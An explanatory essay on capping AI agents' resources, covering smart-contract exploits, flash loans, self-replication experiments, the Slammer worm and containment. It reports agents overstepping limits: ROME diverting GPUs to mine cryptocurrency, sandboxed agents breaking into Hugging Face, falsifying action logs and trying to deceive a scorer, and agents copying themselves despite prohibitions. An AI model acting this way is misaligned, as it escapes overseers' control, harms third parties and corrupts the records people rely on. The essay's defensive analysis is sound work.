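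An earlier model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares concerned resources directly. But Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that the model assumes a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how the resources an agent allocates to each region produce new ones.

A more basic objection is that trained systems may be nothing like optimal agents. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that earned reward in the past, and the resulting system may not aim at reward. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Turner himself has made this argument, and treats it as an open question whether today's leading systems represent shutdown as undesirable.

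In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramar accept that an agent may learn some other goal. They assume that this goal is drawn at random from all the goals that fit how the agent was rewarded in training. Under that assumption, the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. But nobody knows how training selects among such goals, so this assumption is as open to doubt as the original assumption of optimality.

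Designers could try to train an agent not to seek power by penalising it when it does. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that this could teach the agent to seek power discreetly, because power often leads to results that people reward.

Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it helps much in predicting what agents will do. Without knowing an agent's goal, one often can't say which of its options gives it more power, such as when it must choose between $1,000 and a faster computer. The claim is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining almost absolute power, which an office assistant does not. Past behavior is better evidence of what present systems will do.

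### Earning

In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues measured how much money AI agents could take from *smart contracts*. These are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, without anyone approving each payment. The tests used simulated copies, so nobody lost money.

The agents examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two that they could exploit, for a total of $3,694. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or about $1.22 each. Its growth factor was therefore

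3,694 / 3,476 ≈ 1.06.

This is just above the threshold, but the result depends on two contracts. One of them accounted for about $2,500. If GPT-5 had found only that one, its growth factor would have been about 0.72, which would multiply an initial budget by at most 3.6. But the flaw in that contract could have yielded nearly $19,000 a few months earlier, when more money was available to take, and that would have raised the growth factor to about 5.8.

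The calculation counts only the cost of the model, not the work of the people who built the software around it. In the standard set-up, each agent also started with a million units of simulated currency, which a thief with $3,476 would not have. A real agent would also have had competitors. Somebody else recovered the money at risk in one contract while the researchers were arranging a rescue. An attacker independently drained about $1,000 from the other contract four days after the agent found the flaw.

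The agent also could not keep reinvesting at 1.06. It can empty a contract only once, so another scan of the same 2,849 would cost about as much and probably find little. Those contracts had appeared over six months, and to continue, the agent would have to wait for new ones or look elsewhere. The supply of flawed contracts, not the initial budget, therefore limits the total.

That supply can be large. In simulation, the agents took up to $4.6 million from contracts that real attackers had robbed after the models' training data ended, and two flaws accounted for 92% of that total. The amount taken from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held, and more complicated attacks did not bring in noticeably more. As with the queue of invoices, the amount available to take is a better guide to the harm than the agent's budget.

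Newer models probably have a higher growth factor. Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens needed for a successful attack fell by about 70% over four generations of Claude models. The growth factor would not rise in proportion, because GPT-5 spent most of its budget on contracts where it found nothing. But an attacker who chose targets more carefully could reduce that spending too.

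### Borrowing

A lender usually wants collateral or a good credit record, so a trader with $100 can't borrow a million dollars. A *flash loan* avoids this problem because the trader borrows and repays the money within a single blockchain transaction. If the trader doesn't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan. The lender therefore takes almost no risk of default and can lend a large sum to a stranger.

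Suppose a coin costs $1.00 on one exchange and $1.01 on another. With $100, a trader can make $1 by buying on the first and selling on the second. With a flash loan of $1 million and a loan fee of $500, the trader can buy a million coins, sell them for $1,010,000, repay $1,000,500 and keep $9,500. The trader's own money has to cover only the fee for using the blockchain. If that fee is $5, the growth factor for this trade is 1,900, though in practice such a large order would move the prices and reduce the profit.

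The trader's own capital is therefore a poor measure of how much money it can move. A program that checks the account only before and after the transaction records $100 and then about $9,600, but not the borrowed million. During the transaction, the trader can use that million to affect prices or carry out an attack just as if it owned the money. The available loans and the exchanges' rules limit how much it can move.

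If the trade fails, the trader loses only the $5, so an agent with $100 can try twenty times. This is an extreme form of the limited liability that encourages agents with small budgets to gamble.

A spending counter like Ray's would stop the trade if it checked every payment, because the $1,000,500 repayment exceeds any small cap and income does not reduce the count. A counter that recorded only the net result would not stop it. If the agent doesn't need to trade, the operator can more simply refuse it access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

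An agent must repay a flash loan within the same transaction, so it cannot keep the borrowed money. For purchases that take longer than one transaction, ordinary credit, such as a supplier allowing thirty days to pay, is the more serious way around a card limit.

### Diverting computing power

An agent may also use resources that its operator has paid for but intended for something else. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes such a case. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the servers where ROME's developers were training it. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers perform calculations in return for coins.

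The developers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals, and by comparing their times with the training records, the team found that they coincided with episodes in which ROME was running code. The logs showed that ROME itself had used graphics processors (GPUs) assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, and had opened a remote-access channel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. These actions had not been part of its assigned tasks or necessary to complete them.

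The developers call the behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of letting an agent use tools while reinforcement learning optimises it. This fits Omohundro's argument, since money and access are useful for many purposes. But the developers do not show how mining helped ROME earn reward or that ROME had any plan for the money, so the phrase labels the behaviour more than it explains it. Their account of the incident also omits how many GPUs ROME used and how much it mined, so nobody can calculate a growth factor from it.

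A growth factor would fit this case poorly. Mining on rented GPUs may well cost more than it earns, which would put *g* below 1 for anyone who pays the bill, but ROME did not pay, so any coins it mined were free to it. The company's total computing power stayed the same while the amount ROME could use for its own actions grew. The operator's upper bound on such a diversion is all the computing power the agent can reach, which in a training cluster is far more than one agent's task requires.

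The first sign that ROME was diverting resources came from a firewall rather than from the measurements of its training. The developers responded by creating examples of safe behaviour and training the agent on them. This may make diversion less likely, but only restricting what each task's code can reach would limit how much the agent could divert.

### Sharing information and access

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the tests ran in "sandboxes", virtual computers that were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and the agents found ways to use it to post messages to each other and to reach the internet.

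METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what happened after OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for its messaging platform. By 19 July, agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

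Limits on each agent did not stop the group from combining its resources. OpenAI reports that the board let agents pool work and computing power from separate tests. If each agent had been limited to two million tokens, like the purchasing assistant, 1,200 of them would still have had 2.4 billion in total. Some agents acted as recruiters, finding others with little budget left and persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own tasks but give the other agents useful information.

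Shared information made the pooling more effective. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet and posted them. The search used one agent's tokens, and the other agents needed only enough to read its post. METR concludes that the group reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It adds that the difficulty of these milestones is hard to judge, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

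The agents wanted access mainly as a means to other goals. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they hoped to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could deceive it. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and instead collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, which is close to what Omohundro predicted.

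But the incident does not show that agents usually behave this way. OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards, and earlier training had rewarded some agents for probing their surroundings for ways to cheat. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products made such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. Some agents read the board but judged the attack unethical and refused to join.

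The growth stopped after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that METR could not determine, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI did not discover the activity behind the attack until an alert on 19 July, although in late May one of its teams had noticed agents posting messages and reaching the internet. OpenAI estimates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but the system was not running on these tests.

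The incident also affects how operators should measure what agents use. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified records of the agents' actions, though the falsifications were apparently all small experiments. An operator who calculates an agent's resource use from such records could get the wrong total, so the meter has to be out of the agent's reach.

### Agents that pay for themselves

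Once an agent's growth factor stays at 1 or above, it no longer needs anyone to fund it. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe what this would take. Over a period such as a week, the agent's expected revenue must be at least

the cost of running the model + tools + cloud servers + transaction fees + failed attempts.

The growth factor is the revenue divided by these costs, and the condition is met when it is at least 1. The smart-contract study gave a separate figure only for the first of these costs, though it counted the many failed attempts.

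An agent that breaks even on average can still run out of money. Suppose an agent has $100, its costs are $100 a week, and each week it earns either $212 or nothing, with equal chances. Its average growth factor is 1.06, but it has a 50% chance of being broke after a week. It needs reserves or a steadier income to last.

Some parts of such a business already exist. Whoever has the key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the money in it, so an agent can hold funds without a bank account. Some companies accept cryptocurrency for computing power and access to language models. Qu and colleagues also cite an agent that wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Another system they mention reportedly costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. The blog income would just cover that, but the figures come from different systems, and $168 leaves out most of the other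 costs.

They do not report any agent that has covered all its costs for a long period without help, and they acknowledge that evidence for this is limited. They cite a 2.5% success rate on complete freelance projects, which newer models may well have improved on. Few tests measure revenue and costs together, and small mistakes accumulate over long projects. They are therefore projecting from separate abilities when they claim that self-funding agents are possible in the near term, and they assume that an agent can combine those abilities reliably.

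An operator can prevent legitimate earnings from raising the cap by paying them into an account the agent can't use. The purchasing assistant's growth factor for money is then zero, however much it saves or earns, provided it has no other account. If it obtains its own wallet, the operator can still stop it by shutting down the server it runs on. Qu and colleagues point out that this works whatever the agent's balance, until the agent can start copies of itself on other servers.

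## When the agent copies itself

Copying a budget for helpers multiplies it, and so does copying the agent itself if the software gives each copy its own quota. In general, *N* copies with a cap of *c* each can use

*N* × *c*

between them, and the leverage bound rises from *L* × *c* to *L* × *N* × *c*. Unless something limits *N*, a cap on each copy does not bound the total harm at all.

Suppose the purchasing assistant can open new sessions with the same instructions and notes. With a thousand sessions, it would have two billion tokens instead of two million, and a thousand hours of working time. These limits fail because the operator's system gives each session a new allowance. The assistant would still have only $500 if every session used the same card, because the card issuer keeps one running total.

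### What a copy needs

An agent can copy its language model's weights, but every copy needs hardware to run on. Two copies that share one fully occupied processor each get about half its time, so together they can do no more computing than one. The agent gains computing power only if the new copy runs on a machine that the original wasn't using, such as one that belongs to someone else.

The purchasing assistant probably uses a model whose weights stay with the company that provides it, so the assistant can't copy them elsewhere. The provider can also set one limit for all the sessions on the office's account. If the assistant used an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download, it could set up a copy on someone else's computer, where the office's cap of *c* would not apply. The copy could use all of that computer's capacity until somebody turned it off.

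### Doubling until the machines run out

If the number of copies doubles every *d* hours, one copy becomes 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> copies after *t* hours. This cannot continue once suitable machines become scarce, because more and more attempts reach machines that already have a copy. A standard model of this slowdown multiplies the growth rate by the share of machines still free. With *K* suitable machines, the number of copies is then

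*K* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> / (*K* − 1 + 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>).

For a doubling time of one hour and 10,000 suitable machines, this gives:

| Hours | Copies with unlimited machines | Copies with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 7,662 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 9,906 |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 9,994 |

For the first few hours the two columns are almost the same, so an observer can learn little from early growth about the final number of copies. Slowing each copy down lengthens *d*, so the number of copies takes longer to approach 10,000, but only a smaller *K* lowers the final number.

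### The Slammer worm

Computer worms, programs that spread from machine to machine on their own, have already followed this curve. The best-measured fast worm is Slammer, also known as Sapphire. It appeared on 25 January 2003 and was 376 bytes long, about the length of three English sentences. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes, the worm had infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. They counted almost 75,000 infected addresses and believed the true number was higher.

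Though Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, it sent so many copies of itself that networks and database servers stopped working. Airlines cancelled flights and cash machines failed. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, reports that the worm also disabled data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. A limit on program size would have been useless, because Slammer was only 376 bytes long and a limit low enough to stop it would also have blocked almost every useful program.

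The worm's growth slowed because it was running out of machines to infect, as in the model above, and because its own traffic was clogging the network. Without the congestion, the worm, doubling every 8.5 seconds, would have reached 90% of 75,000 machines in less than three minutes. But after about three minutes, its copies were sending a combined 55 million probes a second and could send no more. At that rate, reaching 90% of all internet addresses takes a little over ten minutes.

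Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks, but by then the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, and installing it was the only human action that limited the number of infections, because each patched machine made *K* smaller.

A limit on outgoing data could have given people more time to react. Early on, the average infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second, each a packet of 404 bytes. With an outbound limit of 10 kB/s on every machine, it could have sent only 25 a second. The worm would then have doubled roughly every 23 minutes and taken more than six hours to reach half of its victims. Sites that reacted within an hour would have been in time, although they might not have noticed a worm that had infected only half a dozen machines by then.

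### A much heavier copy

An AI agent is far larger than Slammer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), a Palisade Research study, tested agents that had to install a model with about 119 GB of weights, some 300 million times the size of Slammer. At 10 kB/s, sending the weights would take 138 days. An outbound limit offers little protection if the model is open-weight, though, because the new machine can download the weights from a public website.

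The receiving machine also has to be able to run the model. This one needed two H100s, although smaller models in the same study ran on a single A100, an older Nvidia chip. Few servers reachable from the internet have such chips. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory is probably finding servers that have them and are also easy to break into. Slammer needed only a common database program, so its *K* was at least 75,000. Nobody has measured *K* for an AI agent, and it rises whenever somebody releases a capable model that runs on cheaper hardware.

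### Early tests of replication

RepliBench, a 2025 set of tests by Black and colleagues, divides replication into separate skills: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, setting them up on new hardware and keeping the copy running. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of 20 families of tasks. Allowing ten tries is lenient, because an agent with a 7% chance on each independent try will succeed at least once about half the time. RepliBench also scored the tasks separately, so no agent had to complete them all in one run.

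Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent could make a complete copy of itself on another machine. They gave the agent direct access to that machine, so it skipped the hardest step, which is gaining access. An agent based on Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small open-weight model from Alibaba, succeeded in 70% of attempts.

Both tests measured ability. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents built on 21 models would make too many copies of themselves when nobody had told them to make any. The agents ran on a cluster, a group of computers that share work. In one task, the agent was part of an online service that received more requests than it could handle. The task mainly tested restraint, because starting a few more copies was a reasonable solution and the agent already had permission to use the cluster.

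More than half of the models showed a marked tendency to make more copies than they needed. In ten trials of the overload task, Qwen-2.5-72b made 66 copies and exceeded the necessary number every time. Claude Sonnet 4 made 20 and never exceeded it. Zhang and colleagues then repeated the task with an instruction not to use the cluster's resources, which conflicted with the goal of restoring the service:

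| Model | Trials with copying, standard task | Trials with copying, after the prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32b, without extended reasoning | 100% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looked like one of the safest models in the standard task, yet it ignored the prohibition in every trial. The percentages are rough because each model had only ten trials, but they show that an agent can disregard an instruction not to copy itself, so the instruction doesn't enforce a limit. The agents also stayed within a cluster run by someone else, so an administrator could have removed all the copies at once.

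### From 6% to 81%

Palisade's study tested whether an agent could both break into a computer and install a working copy of a model on it. In each run, the agent received one prompt with these instructions and the name of a target on an isolated network. The target had suitable chips, no defences and a single deliberate flaw, which the agent had to find for itself. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

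The results below leave out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Runs | Gained full control of the target | Installed a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. OpenAI's models improved too. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 failed in all 132 runs they did not refuse, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36.

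The Claude models improved only on the second half of the task. Opus 4 already took control of the target every time, but usually failed to transfer the weights or get the model running. The figures are therefore good evidence that newer models are better at installing AI software on an unfamiliar machine. They provide almost no evidence about progress in breaking into computers, because the targets were too easy to reveal any.

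Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs, and GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82. Counting refusals as failures would reduce their success rates to 7% and 15%. But the models refused inconsistently, and rewording the task could avoid a refusal. Anyone with an open-weight model can also train it to stop refusing.

The Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Only the Qwen models copied themselves. In the longest demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to others in the United States, Finland and India, with each copy attacking the next target. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and nobody intervened until Palisade ended the experiment after the third copy. The researchers had rented all four machines and made sure that each copy could find the next machine.

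Longer chains were less reliable. In tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% for the first target, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets had different flaws, so part of the drop may be due to differences between the tasks rather than between the copies.

A population of copies can tolerate many failures. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a worm, driven by a language model on a single graphics processor, that spread through an isolated network of varied machines. Individual attacks often failed, but the active copies kept retrying difficult targets until one succeeded, and losing any one copy did not stop the others.

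### Where 13,000 copies come from

Palisade also built a public simulator, in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours. The simulator uses the success rates and times from the experiments and assumes an unlimited supply of targets, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. Palisade calls the result an upper limit.

A simple calculation gives about the same number. In the experiments, making a copy took between 30 and 60 minutes. If every attempt takes 45 minutes, there is time for 16 rounds in twelve hours. If every copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability *p*, the average number of copies grows by a factor of 1 + *p* each round. Starting with one agent, the total after 16 rounds is (1 + *p*)<sup>16</sup>:

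| Success rate | Models with this rate in the experiment | Average number of copies after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | Claude Opus 4 | 2.5 |
| 19% | Qwen3.5-122B | 16 |
| 33% | Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-5.4 | 96 |
| 81% | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13,000 |

The total is extremely sensitive to the success rate, which real defences would lower. The last row is also based on every copy being as capable as Opus 4.6, whereas the copies in the experiment ran Qwen3.5-122B. If one Opus agent keeps installing copies of Qwen, and each copy succeeds 19% of the time, there are about 65 copies after twelve hours instead of 13,000. Even 65 is too high for the real world, because the estimate is still based on an unlimited supply of undefended targets with the right chips.

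### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could help AI systems escape human control. They rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative", their lowest grade. They found that neither of the two studies they assessed on the subject, Pan and colleagues' and RepliBench, showed an agent replicating for long without help while facing realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and avoid detection.

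The grade is low partly because Uuk and colleagues' rules let opposing results cancel out. They counted Pan and colleagues' study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. RepliBench is hard to classify as evidence for either side, because a model that succeeds at most kinds of task within ten tries has many of the necessary skills but may still be far from combining them reliably.

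The review did not assess Palisade's study because it stopped searching for studies in August 2025. In Palisade's study, agents broke into machines, copied themselves and continued from the copies without help, which fills one of the gaps. But Palisade supplied the hardware and the flaws, and nobody was defending the targets. The agents never had to find suitable machines on the internet, pay for them or hide from their owners. So nobody has yet demonstrated sustained replication under realistic conditions. That may not change for some time, since a fully realistic test would mean releasing a self-copying agent on the internet, which no responsible researcher would do.

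There is also little evidence that agents would try to replicate without a prompt or some pressure to do so. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using such agents. A resource cap would do little in either case, because a criminal who deliberately releases an agent won't set one, and an agent that escapes is no longer bound by its owner's cap.

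### What a large population would need

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) examines what could happen if AI agents copied themselves, acquired resources and evaded attempts to shut them down. A large population of such agents would need a great deal of hardware, a way to pay for it or steal it, and places to run undetected.

The cost of running copies depends mainly on the size of the model. Renting one A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, so running 10,000 copies of a model that fits on one would cost between $88 million and $175 million a year. Each copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to cover the rental. The blog-writing agent cited by Qu and colleagues earned $29 a day for a week, but 10,000 agents could not all sell the same blog posts. A model that needs two H100s costs $5 to $8 an hour to run, and the most capable models need more hardware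 still. Stolen computing power costs nothing, but the owner may notice that an expensive chip is busy and turn it off.

The population would have to hide its machines to survive. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary of METR's analysis, reports that METR thinks authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden clusters. METR still decided to give less priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and to focus on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances. Similarly, Anthropic removed replication in 2026 from the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects releases.

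### Whether defenders could contain it

Sceptics argue that a rogue population would struggle to get enough chips to grow large. Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, manufacturers could check who buys them, and both could become stricter once they knew of the danger. Rogue agents might then get only a small share of the world's supply. This argument is strongest for models that need a rack of specialised chips. It is weaker for models that run on one graphics card, which a shop may sell to anyone, and weaker still if Koopmanschap and Barten are right that about a million AI chips already have no known owner.

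Defenders can shrink the population of copies without finding every copy at once. The population shrinks if the average copy makes fewer than one new copy before defenders shut it down, just as a budget runs out when its growth factor is below 1. If each attempt to copy takes 45 minutes and 81% of attempts succeed, defenders would have to shut down the average copy within about 56 minutes. If 6% succeed, they would have twelve and a half hours. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In that time, a copy could make 320 attempts, and about 19 would succeed even at the 6% rate.

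Quick detection is therefore unlikely to be enough when targets are weak, but repairing them helps even if it is slow. If defenders removed 9,900 of 10,000 copies and left the machines as vulnerable as before, the remaining hundred could grow back to 5,000 in under seven hours at the hourly doubling rate used earlier. If defenders also repaired the machines, the remaining copies could not spread back to them. The repair that blocked Slammer had been available for six months, but at least 75,000 machines still lacked it.

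Copies in several countries also create a legal problem, because no single court or police force can order the shutdown of machines in Canada, Finland and India. Governments may not even know whom to hold responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

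Michael Vermeer, also at RAND, explored three drastic options that the United States could in theory use alone and at short notice against a rogue AI spread around the world: an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI systems to fight it. None is certain to work, and all could do serious damage. His paper leaves out more local measures, so it doesn't rule out better options. Local measures would probably be enough against today's small models on poorly hidden machines. Whether they would work against copies of a more capable model depends on how little hardware a dangerous model needs, which nobody knows.

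### One cap for all copies

To bound the total harm, an operator has to cap the combined resources of the agent and all its copies. The bound is then *L* × *C*, where *C* is that combined cap, however many copies there are. The operator has to meter every copy, wherever it runs and whatever model it uses. In Palisade's tests, Opus 4.6 installed a different model, so a meter that tracked only Opus would have missed every copy. The meter should instead count everything the agent starts, and everything those programs start in turn, against the same budget.

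Inside its own systems, an operator can use ordinary engineering to hold an agent and its copies to one total budget. Each new copy can receive part of its parent's remaining budget, as in Ye and Tan's contracts, or all the copies can reserve resources from one shared counter before using them. The computers can also be set to block any program that would exceed the total when it tries to start. Kubernetes, the software that managed the cluster in the *Agent Matrix* tests, lets an administrator limit the processors and memory available to a whole group of programs. With such a limit, Qwen-2.5-72b could not have used more than its share, however many copies it tried to make.

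None of this works for a copy on somebody else's computer, because that computer does not check the operator's counter. Once one copy escapes, the guarantee no longer holds, however small the budget of the agent that made it. The operator also has to prevent agents from starting programs on outside machines, by restricting which addresses they can contact and which passwords and accounts they can use. For the purchasing assistant, that means a single token quota for the office's whole account and no ability to sign up for computing services elsewhere.

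Capping copies that have already escaped would require the cooperation of whoever controls the hardware. Cloud companies would have to identify related programs across many customers' accounts and tell their competitors about them. Aguirre proposes chips that stop working unless their permission is renewed. These could limit a copy anywhere in the world without anyone having to find it, provided that whoever grants the permission would refuse it to a rogue agent. But the millions of chips already in use don't have this control and will run any copy that fits on them.
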